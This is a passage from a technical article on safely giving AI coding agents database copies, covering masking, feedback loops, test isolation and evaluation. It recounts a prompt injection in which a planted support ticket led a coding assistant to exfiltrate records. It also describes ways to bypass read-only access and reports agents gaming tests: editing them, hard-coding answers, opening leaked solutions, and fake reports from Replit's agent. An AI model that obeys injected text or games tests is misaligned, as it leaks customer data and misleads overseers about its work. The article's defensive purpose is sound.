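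*MIA-EPT* (2025) measured the risk in one experiment, using an attack designed to detect whether a particular record was used to build the generator, without access to the generator's inner workings. At a setting where the attack wrongly flagged 10% of the records that had not been used, it correctly flagged 22% of those that had. Guessing would have found 10%. If an attacker tests equal numbers of both kinds, about 69% of the flagged records will have been used. A correct match reveals only that someone was in the data, which matters little for a hotel booking site but a great deal for a clinic.

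Synthetic data is a poor first choice for the booking service because the team would have to build a good model, check that it reproduces the duplicates, and still treat the result as possibly confidential.

### Where an unmasked copy's data goes

Giving the agent an unmasked copy protects production from damage, but it can still expose customer data. The agent sends any rows it reads to the model provider as part of the prompt. Those rows may also end up in a saved transcript on the developer's laptop, an error log or a test file the agent adds to the project. Deleting the branch does not delete any of these copies.

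If agents need realistic data, masking should come before branching. When the data is sensitive, Xata recommends making an anonymised clone of production the parent of all the agents' branches. Every branch then starts with masked rows, so no agent can query the real data while a masking script is still running.

Often the agent doesn't need a copy of the customers at all, only a description of the problem. A colleague can run one counting query on production:

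```sql
SELECT copies, count(*) AS addresses
FROM (
  SELECT lower(email) AS address, count(*) AS copies
  FROM customers
  WHERE email IS NOT NULL
  GROUP BY lower(email)
) AS counts
GROUP BY copies
ORDER BY copies;
```

The query ignores capitalization and counts how many addresses occur once, twice and so on. Suppose 197,620 addresses occur once, 1,160 occur twice and 20 occur three times, which accounts for all 200,000 customers. The colleague gives the agent those three numbers, and the agent generates invented customers in the same pattern. The migration then fails on the development database for the same reason as on production, and no customer's address has left the company.

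This works for a known fault. For a change that touches many tables, such as moving bookings between accounts, a masked copy is more likely to reveal unexpected problems. The booking service can reasonably use seed data for everyday work and a masked copy for larger migrations. An unmasked copy is hard to justify for an agent whose prompts go to an outside provider.

### Instructions hidden in rows

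Besides private information, copied rows can contain prompt injections. Customers write their own names, reviews and support tickets, so an attacker can put an instruction in any of these fields. When the agent reads the row, the instruction enters the same prompt as the user's request, and the model may act on it. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) gives the example of a merchant who hides an instruction in a product description so that agents will misreport competitors' prices.

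In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis showed that a planted support ticket could lead a developer's coding assistant to copy private records to a place where the attacker could read them. The assistant was using a connector that gives coding agents access to databases on Supabase. Willison (2025) attributes the danger to the connector's combination of access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders and a way to send information out. He also notes that the assistant's account bypassed row-level security, the database rules that limit which rows an account can see.

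Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that no customer had reported a leak through the connector and that any agent with similar access has the same weakness. It denies that the connector bypasses row-level security, but concedes that the account in the demonstration had higher privileges. The two sources therefore agree on the main point, that row-level security still applied to ordinary accounts but the assistant was using a more privileged one.

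Supabase had already tried to fix the problem by adding warnings to query results, telling the model not to follow commands inside them. It also experimented with models that look for dangerous content. Supabase says these measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. Its main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data, and to use a development, staging or branched database, or masked data, instead.

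A branch with unmasked rows contains the same private records and planted ticket as production, so the attack could also work there if the agent had a way to send data out. Masking email addresses doesn't remove an instruction from a ticket's text. Invented tickets solve both problems. If the agent must read real tickets, the team can remove the private tables from the copy or block the agent's outgoing connections, except the one to the model provider, which has to stay open.

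For companies that run the whole system themselves, Supabase suggests CaMeL, a design in which one model reads the untrusted text and a separate one controls the tools. Even on an isolated database with no private rows, a planted instruction could lead an ordinary agent to write a harmful migration, which a reviewer would have to catch.

### Read-only access to production

Read-only access protects live records only if the agent can't bypass it. PostgreSQL has a setting that makes new transactions read-only, but a session can turn it off. Withholding the right to write to each table is stronger, but a database can also contain functions that run with their owner's rights, and by default any role may call them. If the booking service has such a function for cancelling a booking, an agent with no right to change the bookings table could still cancel one by calling the function in a query. The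 administrator has to remove the right to call these functions too.

Supabase's read-only mode was meant to prevent unwanted changes, but the company still considers prompt injection the main concern when that mode is on. The agent can read a planted instruction, look up private records and send them out through another route, such as a web request.

An administrator can reduce the exposure by giving the agent access only to a view, a saved query that behaves like a table. For the booking service, a view that returns the number of duplicate addresses, but not the addresses, would have been enough. But someone has to foresee each question, and an agent investigating an unfamiliar fault needs to ask new ones, some of which will involve individual customers.

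### Rules about how data may flow

Ang and colleagues propose data-flow rules for this situation. Ordinary permissions determine who may read a table. A data-flow rule determines what a query may do with the rows, for instance that it may release totals but no individual's records. The booking service could require every row of a result to combine at least ten customers. In the rule language that Summers describes, this would be:

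```
SOURCE customers
CONSTRAINT COUNT(DISTINCT customers.id) >= 10
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

Suppose the agent asks for the number of customers in each town. A program called Passant, which sits in front of the database, rewrites the query before it runs:

1. It adds a hidden column that counts the different customers behind each row of the result.
2. It adds a filter that removes every row where that count is below ten.
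3. It drops the hidden column, so the agent receives an ordinary list without the smallest towns.

A rule can also restrict writes. In the researchers' main example, an agent prepares tax returns, and a rule rejects any business expense that doesn't come from a real receipt. Another rule could block some hidden instructions by keeping outsiders' text out of results that will enter a prompt.

Passant enforces such rules by calculating only the totals that a rule needs while the query is running. The more obvious method, recording every input behind every output, can slow a query by a factor of 10,000. On TPC-H, a standard set of business queries for comparing databases, Passant added almost no time on average in five database programs. In a closer test of one of them, DuckDB, a single query was a clear exception because Passant had to replace a quick check for matching rows with a full join.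 These tests used a very simple rule, so they provide little evidence of how much complicated rules would slow a query.

Ang and colleagues compare this with asking a language model whether a query breaks a rule. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 took between 0.8 and 2.2 seconds per check and achieved an F1 score of only 0.4. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real violations that it catches:

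F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect F1 score is 1. If there are ten violations and a model raises ten alarms, four of them correct, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.4. A model that catches all ten violations but also raises 30 false alarms has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, which also gives an F1 of 0.4. The published score therefore doesn't show whether a model would let most violations through or mainly waste people's time with false alarms.

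The test was also small, with only 13 queries. Summers reports running each one five times, but the repeats do not add new kinds of query. The models saw only the query, the rule and the first 100 rows of the result. A typical rule concerned the average of a quantity in the underlying table, which nobody could reliably calculate from that information. The low score therefore partly reflects what the models were given. Both companies have since released newer models.

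In another of Summers's tests, GPT-5.2 received a description of the permitted status changes, such as from A to B, and judged 1,000 simple updates without a mistake. Passant also made no mistakes and was about 100 times faster. The better argument for enforcing rules in the database is that the result doesn't depend on a model's judgement, however good the model becomes.

The rules also have a serious gap, because Passant checks one query at a time. Suppose the agent asks for the total spending of all customers in a town and gets €48,200, then asks for the same total without customer 101 and gets €47,350. Both totals combine more than ten people, but the agent can subtract one from the other to learn that customer 101 spent €850. Ang and colleagues give a similar example with an employee's travel expenses. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), an earlier paper on data-flow rules, had already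 identified sequences of queries as a challenge.

Passant also can't track data once the agent has copied it into a file or a Python program. The researchers want to extend the rules to whole workflows, but their prototype covers only single queries. A company that gives an agent read access to production could use such rules to limit what each query returns, but it would still have to assume that a persistent agent can piece together individual records.

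## How an agent changes, tests and resets its database

Once the booking service's agent has its own database with usable data, it can find out whether a migration works by running it. It does this in a feedback loop, in which it repeatedly makes a change, runs a check, reads the result and revises. A disposable database makes this practical because the agent can undo a failed attempt with one reset.

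### The parts of the loop

A working loop has five parts, and the agent runs into a different problem when each one is missing:

| Part | At the booking service | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A known start | A fresh copy of the template database | The agent can't tell whether its change or a leftover caused the result |
| A change | A migration file | The agent can't repeat elsewhere what worked here |
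| A check | Queries and tests that can fail | The agent stops when its work looks finished |
| A readable result | An error that names the rule and the value | The agent has to guess what went wrong |
| A reset | Dropping the copy and making another | Each attempt runs on the remains of the last |

Changes left behind by a failed migration can make a faulty one appear to work. Suppose the agent's first attempt adds a column and then fails. The second attempt leaves out the command that adds the column but still succeeds, because the column is already there. The same file will fail on production, where the column doesn't exist. PingCAP, the company behind the TiDB database, uses the term "schema drift" for a structure that a half-finished migration leaves behind and that no version of the application expects.

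A second run can also apply the same change twice. *Why Agent Loops Fail in Production* (2026), by another database vendor, Cockroach Labs, lists this among the common failures of agent loops. Suppose a script adds €10 of credit to each of 50,000 customers but stops with an error after 30,000. If the agent repairs the script and runs it again, those 30,000 customers get €20 each. Cockroach Labs recommends putting the whole script in one transaction, which prevents this. Resetting the database before the second run also prevents it if the agent is working on a disposable copy.

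A query can run without error and still return a result that is hard for an agent to learn from. In one example from *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025), an agent searches for "CA" in a column that spells out state names. The query is valid, but it returns no rows and no hint of the reason. The paper proposes databases that give agents more explanation.

Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of such hints. OpenAI's o3 model made two attempts at each of 22 tasks that required data from two separate databases. Without hints, it ran an average of 12.67 SQL queries per attempt, about seven of which only explored the tables and columns. With hints, such as which column held the relevant information, the average fell to 10.38. The researchers don't say whether hints raised the share of correct answers, which was about half without them.

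### Ways to return to an earlier state

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration*, distinguish three ways to restore an earlier state. Applied to a database, they are:

- Replay: start from the initial state and run every step again up to the desired point. This needs no stored copy but takes longer as the steps accumulate.
- Snapshot: save the state and load it when needed. This takes up storage, but the number of earlier steps doesn't affect the loading time.
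- Backtracking: run a reverse operation for each step.

Many migration tools support backtracking with "down" scripts. A down script can remove a column the migration added, but it can't restore deleted accounts unless a copy exists. Xu and colleagues consider backtracking unsuitable for general use because many operations, such as deleting a file, have no reverse operation. Zhang describes two other makeshift methods. The agent can copy the affected rows into scratch tables, which doesn't cover schema changes, or the application can keep its own undo log, which amounts to building a database inside the database.

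An agent can sometimes return to an intermediate version of its database instead of starting over. In an example from *BranchBench*, an agent adds loyalty tiers to a customer table. It creates one branch and adds an empty column there, then creates a second branch from the first and fills in the column. A test query shows that almost every customer is in the lowest tier. The agent returns to the first branch, where the column is still empty, creates a third branch from it and tries new thresholds, which pass.

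*Planarian* distinguishes a fork from a rollback. A rollback returns the agent's environment to a saved state, while a fork starts a new branch from that state and leaves the existing branch running so the agent can compare them. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) proposes Linux extensions that fork files and running programs, then keep only the changes from whichever attempt commits first.

If the database is restored to an earlier version but the code is not, the tests fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's work. PingCAP's researchers built a prototype called TINE to prevent this and described it in a paper for SIGMOD 2026, a database research conference. After each instruction from the user, TINE records a revision that identifies the code version, the database branch and the sandbox in which the agent ran. Each new revision's database branch starts from the previous revision's branch.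 If a schema change goes wrong, TINE checks out the earlier code, restores the agent's conversation and continues on a clean branch. If a deployment fails, TINE puts the error log into a new prompt and starts a repair as the next revision.

PingCAP gives no measurements showing that agents complete more work this way. TINE creates one branch per instruction, but an agent may make many attempts at a single instruction, so it can still need to reset the database between attempts. Creating a branch takes minutes. If it takes two minutes and the agent then works for three, the agent spends 40% of its time waiting. The prototype allows only one line of revisions at a time, and people have to merge data from different branches themselves.

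The harness has to keep a record of what failed when it resets the database. If it also clears the agent's prompt, the model may well produce the same bad migration again. Cockroach Labs points out that restoring a database doesn't restore the loop's place in its work or its memory of earlier steps, so the harness has to store these separately. A short note about the failure is often enough, such as "deleting the newer accounts left some bookings without a customer."

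Either the agent or a script can reset the database. In *Database branching for AI coding agents*, published by Xata, Singh reports that a short instruction file was enough to get coding agents to create branches, but gives no success rate and suggests stricter tools for cases such as accidental use of a production database's address. A script that makes a fresh copy of the database before every attempt works even when the model ignores the instructions.

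### What each kind of check can reveal

The following checks run from weakest to strongest as evidence that a migration has changed existing data correctly:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | A command that the database can't interpret | Everything about the data |
| Unit test | A fault in one small part of the application | Faults in the database, which unit tests often replace with a stand-in |
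| Constraint violation | Rows that break a rule in the schema | Damage that no rule forbids |
| Integration test | Faults in how the application and the database work together | Situations that no test covers |
| Comparison before and after | Missing, extra or misplaced rows | Wrong changes that leave the compared figures the same |

The order would be different for other work. If the agent were correcting a price calculation, a good unit test would rank near the top.

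The booking service's registration page shows why integration tests rank above unit tests here. Once email addresses have to be unique, the database will reject a visitor who registers with an existing address. A unit test may still pass because its stand-in database accepts everything. An integration test submits the real form to the real application and reveals that the visitor gets an error page instead of a polite message.

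A query plan gives the agent feedback on speed. PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN` command shows how the database would run a query, such as whether it would read a whole table or use an index. If the login page looks up the lower-case form of an email address, an ordinary index on the email column doesn't help, and the plan shows that PostgreSQL would read all 200,000 customer rows. Plans from a tiny database are misleading because PostgreSQL usually reads all of a 50-row table even when a good index exists. The agent also has to be careful with `EXPLAIN ANALYZE`, which runs the query to time it, so using it on a `DELETE` deletes the rows.

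The agent should usually run the fastest checks first, even if they are weak. Suppose the migration and the comparison together take 20 seconds and the integration tests take three minutes. If the migration loses bookings, an agent that compares the figures first finds out three minutes sooner.

### The booking migration, attempt by attempt

The booking service's seed data has 50 invented customers with 50 different addresses. The agent's first migration is one command:

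```sql
CREATE UNIQUE INDEX customers_email_unique
  ON customers (lower(email));
```

A unique index enforces the same rule as a unique constraint, and this one ignores case because it compares addresses in lower case. The command succeeds on the seed data, and an agent with no other database would report the task as done.

The team also has a masked copy of a quarter of the customers, which keeps accounts with the same address together. It has 50,000 accounts and 180,000 bookings. Of its 49,688 addresses, 302 occur twice and five occur three times, which makes 312 duplicate accounts. On this copy, PostgreSQL rejects the migration:

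```
ERROR:  could not create unique index "customers_email_unique"
DETAIL:  Key (lower(email))=(p1@masked.invalid) is duplicated.
```

The message contains one address but not the number of others with the same problem. An agent that repaired only the address in each message would need 307 repairs, which would take more than two and a half hours at 30 seconds each. The agent can instead find the full extent of the problem with one query that counts the duplicates.

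Before anything changes the rows, the project's check script records how many bookings belong to each address:

```sql
CREATE VIEW bookings_by_address AS
SELECT lower(c.email) AS address, count(b.id) AS bookings
FROM customers c
LEFT JOIN bookings b ON b.customer_id = c.id
GROUP BY lower(c.email);

CREATE TABLE check_before AS
SELECT * FROM bookings_by_address;
```

The agent's second attempt deletes every account that has an older account with the same address, then creates the index:

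```sql
DELETE FROM customers c
USING customers older
WHERE lower(older.email) = lower(c.email)
  AND older.id < c.id;
```

The 312 deleted accounts had 874 bookings. What happens to these depends on a setting of the foreign key that connects each booking to its customer:

| Foreign key setting | Effect of deleting the accounts | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| `NO ACTION`, the default | PostgreSQL refuses | An error message |
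| `CASCADE` | PostgreSQL deletes the 874 bookings too | No error, but the number of bookings falls to 179,126 |
| `SET NULL` | PostgreSQL keeps the bookings but erases their customer numbers | No error, and the number of bookings stays at 180,000 |

The booking service uses `SET NULL` because it has to keep financial records after a customer closes an account. The deletion therefore causes no error, the index succeeds, and even a simple count of bookings looks right. A test that forbids bookings without a customer wouldn't work either, because the copy already had 1,240 of them from closed accounts. The script has to compare the figures before and after:

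```sql
SELECT count(*) AS changed_addresses
FROM check_before AS earlier
FULL JOIN bookings_by_address AS later USING (address)
WHERE earlier.bookings IS DISTINCT FROM later.bookings;
```

The query returns 281 addresses whose number of bookings has changed. The deleted accounts at the other 26 addresses had no bookings. The agent can't repair this by running another command on the same copy, because the erased customer numbers were the only record of who had made the bookings. It drops the copy, makes a new one and reruns the first part of the check script. The previous failure hadn't required a reset, because PostgreSQL undoes everything a failed command has changed.

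In the third attempt, the agent moves the bookings before it deletes anything:

```sql
BEGIN;

CREATE TEMP TABLE merges ON COMMIT DROP AS
SELECT id AS old_id,
       min(id) OVER (PARTITION BY lower(email)) AS kept_id
FROM customers;

UPDATE bookings b
SET customer_id = m.kept_id
FROM merges m
WHERE b.customer_id = m.old_id
  AND m.old_id <> m.kept_id;

DELETE FROM customers c
USING merges m
WHERE c.id = m.old_id
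  AND m.old_id <> m.kept_id;

CREATE UNIQUE INDEX customers_email_unique
  ON customers (lower(email));

COMMIT;
```

The temporary table pairs each account with the oldest account at the same address. The migration moves the bookings to the oldest account, deletes the others and creates the index. These are the results of all three attempts on the masked copy:

| Attempt | Customers | Bookings without a customer | Addresses with changed bookings | Unique index |
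|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Index only | 50,000 | 1,240 | 0 | Fails |
| 2. Delete duplicates | 49,688 | 2,114 | 281 | Succeeds |
| 3. Merge duplicates | 49,688 | 1,240 | 0 | Succeeds |

If the agent had checked only whether the index was created, it would have handed over the second migration. At the same rate, that migration would have separated more than 3,000 bookings in the full customer table from the people who made them. Because the agent was working on a copy, it could undo the mistake with one reset.

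The third migration may still be wrong, because some couples share an email address and none of these checks tests whether two accounts belong to the same person. A colleague could count the pairs in the production database that have different names, but somebody at the company would still have to decide what to do with them.

### Experiments on feedback

Researchers have returned execution results to models since at least 2023, when methods such as Self-Debug and Reflexion had a model revise its work after reading errors or test results. More recently, Xu and colleagues disabled exploration, by which they mean acting in an environment, observing the outcome and using it to plan the next steps. Accuracy fell from 30.6% to 3.4% on Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

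Their short workshop paper doesn't name the model, give the number of tasks or explain how they disabled exploration. If the agent had to write its commands without seeing any output, it also couldn't look at the files before it started. The drop would then reflect both not knowing the starting point and not knowing whether an attempt had worked, and only the second concerns feedback on a change. The result is good evidence that agents need to see what they are working on, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from testing and revising.

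*BranchBench* cites the same two numbers for a different claim, that Monte Carlo tree search raised success from 3.4% to 30.6%. Xu and colleagues separately report a smaller gain for tree search in their paper, 20 percentage points over pass@2 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Pass@2 gives the agent two fresh attempts and counts a success if either works.

That gain is also uncertain, because the researchers used a selected subset of tasks and don't say how many it contained. If it had ten tasks, a gain of 20 points would mean two more successes. They also don't say whether the tree search used more calls to the model than the two fresh attempts. In DAPLab's later test, tree search with Docker checkpoints did only about as well as 20 fresh attempts.

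Liu and colleagues tested whether more requests to a database help a model answer questions by writing SQL. They used BIRD, a standard set of such questions, with two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In one version, a single agent ran queries one after another until it settled on an answer. In the other, several agents tried independently and another agent chose among their answers. Success rose by 14% to 70% as the number of requests increased.

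More attempts helped in both versions, even though the independent agents couldn't learn from each other's results. Some of the improvement in the first version may therefore come from having more chances rather than from feedback. A better experiment would give two groups of agents the same tasks and number of attempts, but hide the check results from one group.

Usage figures from Neon show that agents work this way, but not that it helps them. Liu and colleagues write that agents at Neon created 20 times more branches and performed 50 times more rollbacks than people. They give no dates, number of users or method, and don't say whether the figures are totals or averages per task. Agents with the same habits as people would create 20 times as many branches if they did 20 times as many tasks.

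If both ratios cover the same users and period, agents rolled back 2.5 times as often per branch. Agents may be trying things and discarding them, or their harness may roll back after every test, whether the test passes or not. The figures are more useful for planning database capacity than for deciding whether agents with branches write better migrations.

### How tests guided the port of Bun

One of the largest published examples of such a loop involved a programming tool, not a database. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and in May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had agents translate its 535,496 lines of Zig code into Rust, another programming language. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did most of the work in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the model's success,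 but he also describes what went wrong.

Bun already had a test suite written in TypeScript. The tests check what Bun does rather than how its code works, so they didn't need to be rewritten for the Rust version. On one version of Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks.

The agents began with a simpler signal. None of the translated code worked at first, and the Rust compiler, which rejects code that breaks the language's rules, reported about 16,000 errors. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, quotes Sumner's description of this stage:

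1. A script ran the compiler on one part of the code and grouped the errors by file.
2. Agents fixed the errors.
3. Two other agents looked for mistakes in each fix.
4. Another agent applied their corrections.

Once the program compiled and could start, the agents did the same with failing tests. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He writes that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and that he checked by hand that they were running.

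The reviewing agents found faults that the compiler had missed. In one case, the new code freed memory that another part of the program was still using. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the first agent's reasoning, and Sumner told them to look for ways the code was wrong. He also told them to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, because agents had started to write long comments defending bad code.

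The port still introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired. One resembles the booking migration that passed on 50 rows. An agent had left a temporary value in the code, which reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. All the tests passed, but real projects reached the limit. In another case, the agent had put a necessary command inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, the versions that users run, so the fault appeared only in those builds. Sumner's count dates from 8 July, six weeks before the team released the Rust version as *Bun 1.4* (2026), so wider use may have revealed more faults.

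The agents also needed isolation from each other. About two minutes after Sumner started them on the full translation, several began running Git commands that set aside or discarded changes in a folder they all shared. He told them not to use those commands and divided the work among four separate copies of the project, with 16 agents on each. Agents that share a development database can disrupt each other's work in the same way.

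The case doesn't show how much the tests contributed, because nobody tried porting Bun without them. Sumner also spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting their instructions. Gergely, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, concludes that such a project needs an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely strong set of tests. Few companies have tests as thorough as Bun's, and the booking service's team would have to write the comparison of bookings before their agent could learn from it.

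### Time, money and loops that do not end

Sumner puts the cost of the port at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The agents produced 690 million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and used about 78 billion tokens of input, most of it text that the system had already processed and stored. That is about 113 input tokens for every output token. Long loops have this pattern because the harness sends the growing prompt back to the model after each tool call. Cutting a 2,000-line error log to the lines that matter therefore saves money on every later step.

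Tests can also overload the machine they run on. Some of Bun's tests write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes. Sumner found that asking the agents to be careful wasn't enough, so he set limits on memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

Suppose one attempt on the booking service takes five minutes: 90 seconds for the model, 30 seconds to reset the copy and run the migration, and three minutes for the tests. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the agent needs two attempts on average, or ten minutes. It would fail six times in a row in one task out of 64.

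Some tasks are impossible for the agent. It may lack a permission, such as permission to create the scratch database that Prisma needs, or its requirements may conflict. If one test requires unique addresses and another requires that a couple who share an address keep separate accounts, every migration that passes the first test fails the second. The agent can alternate between fixing one test and fixing the other for hours, and each attempt will look like progress because it fixes the latest error.

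Suppose that 10% of the booking service's tasks are impossible in this way and the other 90% have a 50% chance of success at each attempt. Out of 6,400 tasks, all 640 impossible ones and about 90 of the 5,760 possible ones will fail six times. A task that has failed six times therefore has an 88% chance of being impossible (640 ÷ 730 ≈ 0.88). A seventh attempt is rarely worth the money, so the company should limit the number of attempts.

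A harness can often stop earlier by comparing results. If the same error appears twice after a reset, or two errors keep alternating, more attempts are unlikely to help.

Other loops are sure to end because each check narrows the search. In another example from *BranchBench*, an agent looks for the one transaction among 1,000 that damaged a database. It replays the first 500 on a branch and checks for the damage. If the damage is there, it tries the first 250 on a new branch, and if not, it tries the first 750. Each check halves the remaining possibilities, so the agent needs at most ten checks. The search works only if the check reliably detects the damage and the database starts from the same state every time.

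When the agent reaches its limit, it should hand over its latest migration, the check that failed and a short record of what it tried. With the couple's accounts, a colleague could see from that record that the two tests contradict each other, and the company could then decide which rule it wants.

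## Why the testing database and the tests stay out of the agent's reach

There are two reasons to keep an agent out of a shared testing database, even though it contains no live customer records. When several people and agents write to one database, they can spoil each other's results. The company also learns little from a test if the agent that has to pass it can change it or read the expected answers.

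### Two agents in one database

Suppose two of the booking service's agents share the testing database. Agent A is preparing the migration that merges duplicate accounts. Agent B is writing code that gives every new customer a welcome voucher. Both use the address test@example.com in their tests.

| Time | What happens | Result | What is really true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent A adds a customer with a voucher and leaves the rows there | | |
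| 10:05 | Agent B registers a customer and looks for a voucher under that address | Pass | Agent B's code creates no voucher, and the test found agent A's |
| 10:10 | Agent A's migration merges the two accounts into the older one | Pass | The migration works as intended |
| 10:15 | Agent B looks up its new customer by number | Fail | Agent B's registration code works, but the migration deleted the row |

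At 10:05, agent B stops looking for a fault that is still there. At 10:15, it starts repairing code that works.

Software researchers call such tests order-dependent because their results depend on what ran before them. *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2025) would call the customer lookup a "victim" because it passes alone but fails after something else changes the shared data. The voucher test is "brittle" because it fails alone and passes only after something else supplies the data it needs. Running each test on its own fresh copy would reveal both errors.

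Data that an agent leaves in the database can also distort its own later tests. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) lists this problem among the causes of unreliable results in tests that models write for database systems. The agent can reset its own copy of the database, but resetting a shared one would destroy other people's work.

Collisions become almost certain as more agents share the database. Suppose six agents work at once, each using the database for three and a half minutes of every five-minute attempt. If they work independently, an agent using the database has it to itself only 0.3⁵ of the time, or about 0.24%. The agents could take turns, but six attempts would then occupy the database for 21 minutes, while agents with separate copies would all finish in five minutes.

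### What studies of parallel agents found

The closest evidence concerns shared files. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 354 programming tasks to Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code. Each agent did every task twice, once alone and once with permission to start parallel sub-agents. The researchers found 804 coordination failures in 650 of the 1,062 runs that allowed sub-agents.

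A third of these failures (267) involved shared files or a shared environment. In 213 of them, agents wrote to the same or related files without coordinating. The other 54 resemble the voucher example. In one, two sub-agents each deleted and recreated the folder `/tmp/t1` for their test data, and one then continued with the other's data. In another, a sub-agent replaced the machine's Git program, which changed the results of later commands in the same run.

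The figures show how parallel runs go wrong, but not how many tasks failed as a result. Some runs passed every test even though one agent had overwritten another's work. On the other hand, a main agent coordinated these sub-agents, while agents working for different colleagues usually have no coordinator.

Messages between agents may not help much. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) tested pairs of agents whose separate requirements had to fit together in the same code. In all seven combinations of harness and model, a single agent given both agents' requirements succeeded more often than the pair. Telling the agents about each other and letting them communicate brought only small gains.

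Separate databases stop agents from disturbing each other while they work, but their finished changes can still conflict. Suppose agent B also writes code that creates a new customer row for every booking made without logging in. This works on agent B's copy, where addresses don't have to be unique, and agent A's unique index works on agent A's copy. Once the company combines the two changes, a guest who books twice gets an error. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) demonstrates such failures in agent experiments with 12 real helper functions. The experiments were limited to the web framework Django, and the paper doesn't estimate how common these failures are in everyday work.

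The team needs a shared testing database to test changes together. It is most useful when the team knows exactly which changes it contains. If a release process adds finished changes one at a time, a new failure probably comes from the latest change or from how it interacts with earlier ones. If agents also experiment there, the failure could come from any of the rows they left behind.

### How a test stops measuring the work

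A passed test is useful evidence only if a faulty change would probably have failed it. An agent can easily destroy that evidence in the booking service's comparison of bookings, because the check script saves the original counts in a table called `check_before`, in a database that the agent owns. Suppose the agent deletes the duplicate accounts and the comparison shows 281 changed addresses. The agent assumes the saved counts are out of date, deletes the table and runs the first part of the script again. The new counts describe the damaged data, so the comparison now shows no changes, although 874 bookings have lost their customer.

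Suppose that agents hand over 100 migrations, 20 of them faulty, and that an honest test would catch 18 of the faulty ones:

| What agents do when the test fails | Migrations that pass | Share of those that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over the failure unchanged | 82 | 98% |
| Force a pass half the time | 91 | 88% |
| Force a pass every time | 100 | 80% |

In the last row, the company knows no more than it did before the test. The test can still be useful to the agent while it works, so the company should use several kinds of test for different purposes:

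| Kind of test | What a pass can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent writes for itself | The change does what the agent took the task to mean | Whether the agent understood the task |
| Visible tests the agent may not edit | The change works for the examples the team chose | Whether it works for other data |
| Hidden tests run afterwards on a fresh database | The change works for examples the agent couldn't tailor it to | Cases that nobody tested, and mistakes in the tests |

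A visible test for the email migration might contain three pairs of duplicate accounts. A migration that hard-codes those six account numbers and merges the pairs would pass that test but fail a hidden one with different pairs. Testing on a fresh database also matters because the agent's own copy may contain a column or a repaired row that its migration file doesn't produce.

The company also has to run the tests itself, because an agent's statement that they passed is weaker evidence than a result from a separate process. Lemkin, for example, complained that Replit's agent produced fake reports.

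### Tests that no honest solution can pass

When a system satisfies a check but defeats its purpose, researchers call it reward hacking. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured this by giving models tests that contradicted the task. They started with 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source projects, and 103 short programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They made two impossible versions of each:

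- In the one-off version, they changed one expected result. If the description says that a function should return 4, the test demands 5.
- In the conflicting version, they kept the original test and added a contradictory one, so the function has to return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

The researchers told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. They counted every pass as cheating. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the short problems, it cheated in 2.9% of the one-off versions.

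The 54% figure is the more convincing of the two high figures. In a one-off task, a model might take the changed test as a correction to the description, despite the instructions, but it can't interpret a contradiction that way.

Some models edited the tests. Others recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or counted the calls to a function and gave a different answer the second time. GPT-5 once created a value that counted as equal to any text. Making the tests read-only prevented edits, which were the Claude models' main method, but not the other tricks. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero. That is partly a result of the study's design, since the tests made impossible demands, which a model can't easily satisfy without seeing them.

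The prompt's wording made a large difference on the short problems. The strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting versions from 92% to 1%, though OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the longer SWE-bench tasks, strict wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

### Answers left in the agent's folder

*ImpossibleBench* tested models from 2025. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) ran four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the impossible tasks from *ImpossibleBench*, and they cheated on 78% to 100% of them. This doesn't establish that newer models cheat more, because the prompt alone can change the rate so much. The same four models cheated on at most 2% of tasks in EvilGenie, another benchmark for reward hacking, so a rate from one benchmark is a poor guide to the rate in another setting.

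Roth and colleagues' main experiment is closer to a company's situation. They took 89 tasks that agents carry out in a terminal and put the solution and the grading tests in a folder called `admin`, as if someone had left them there by accident. A program recorded every access to these files. Five models did the tasks with different instructions, and these are the shares of runs in which they opened the files:

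| Model | No warning | General warning against exploiting a weakness | Told not to open solution or test files | Told not to read the `admin` folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
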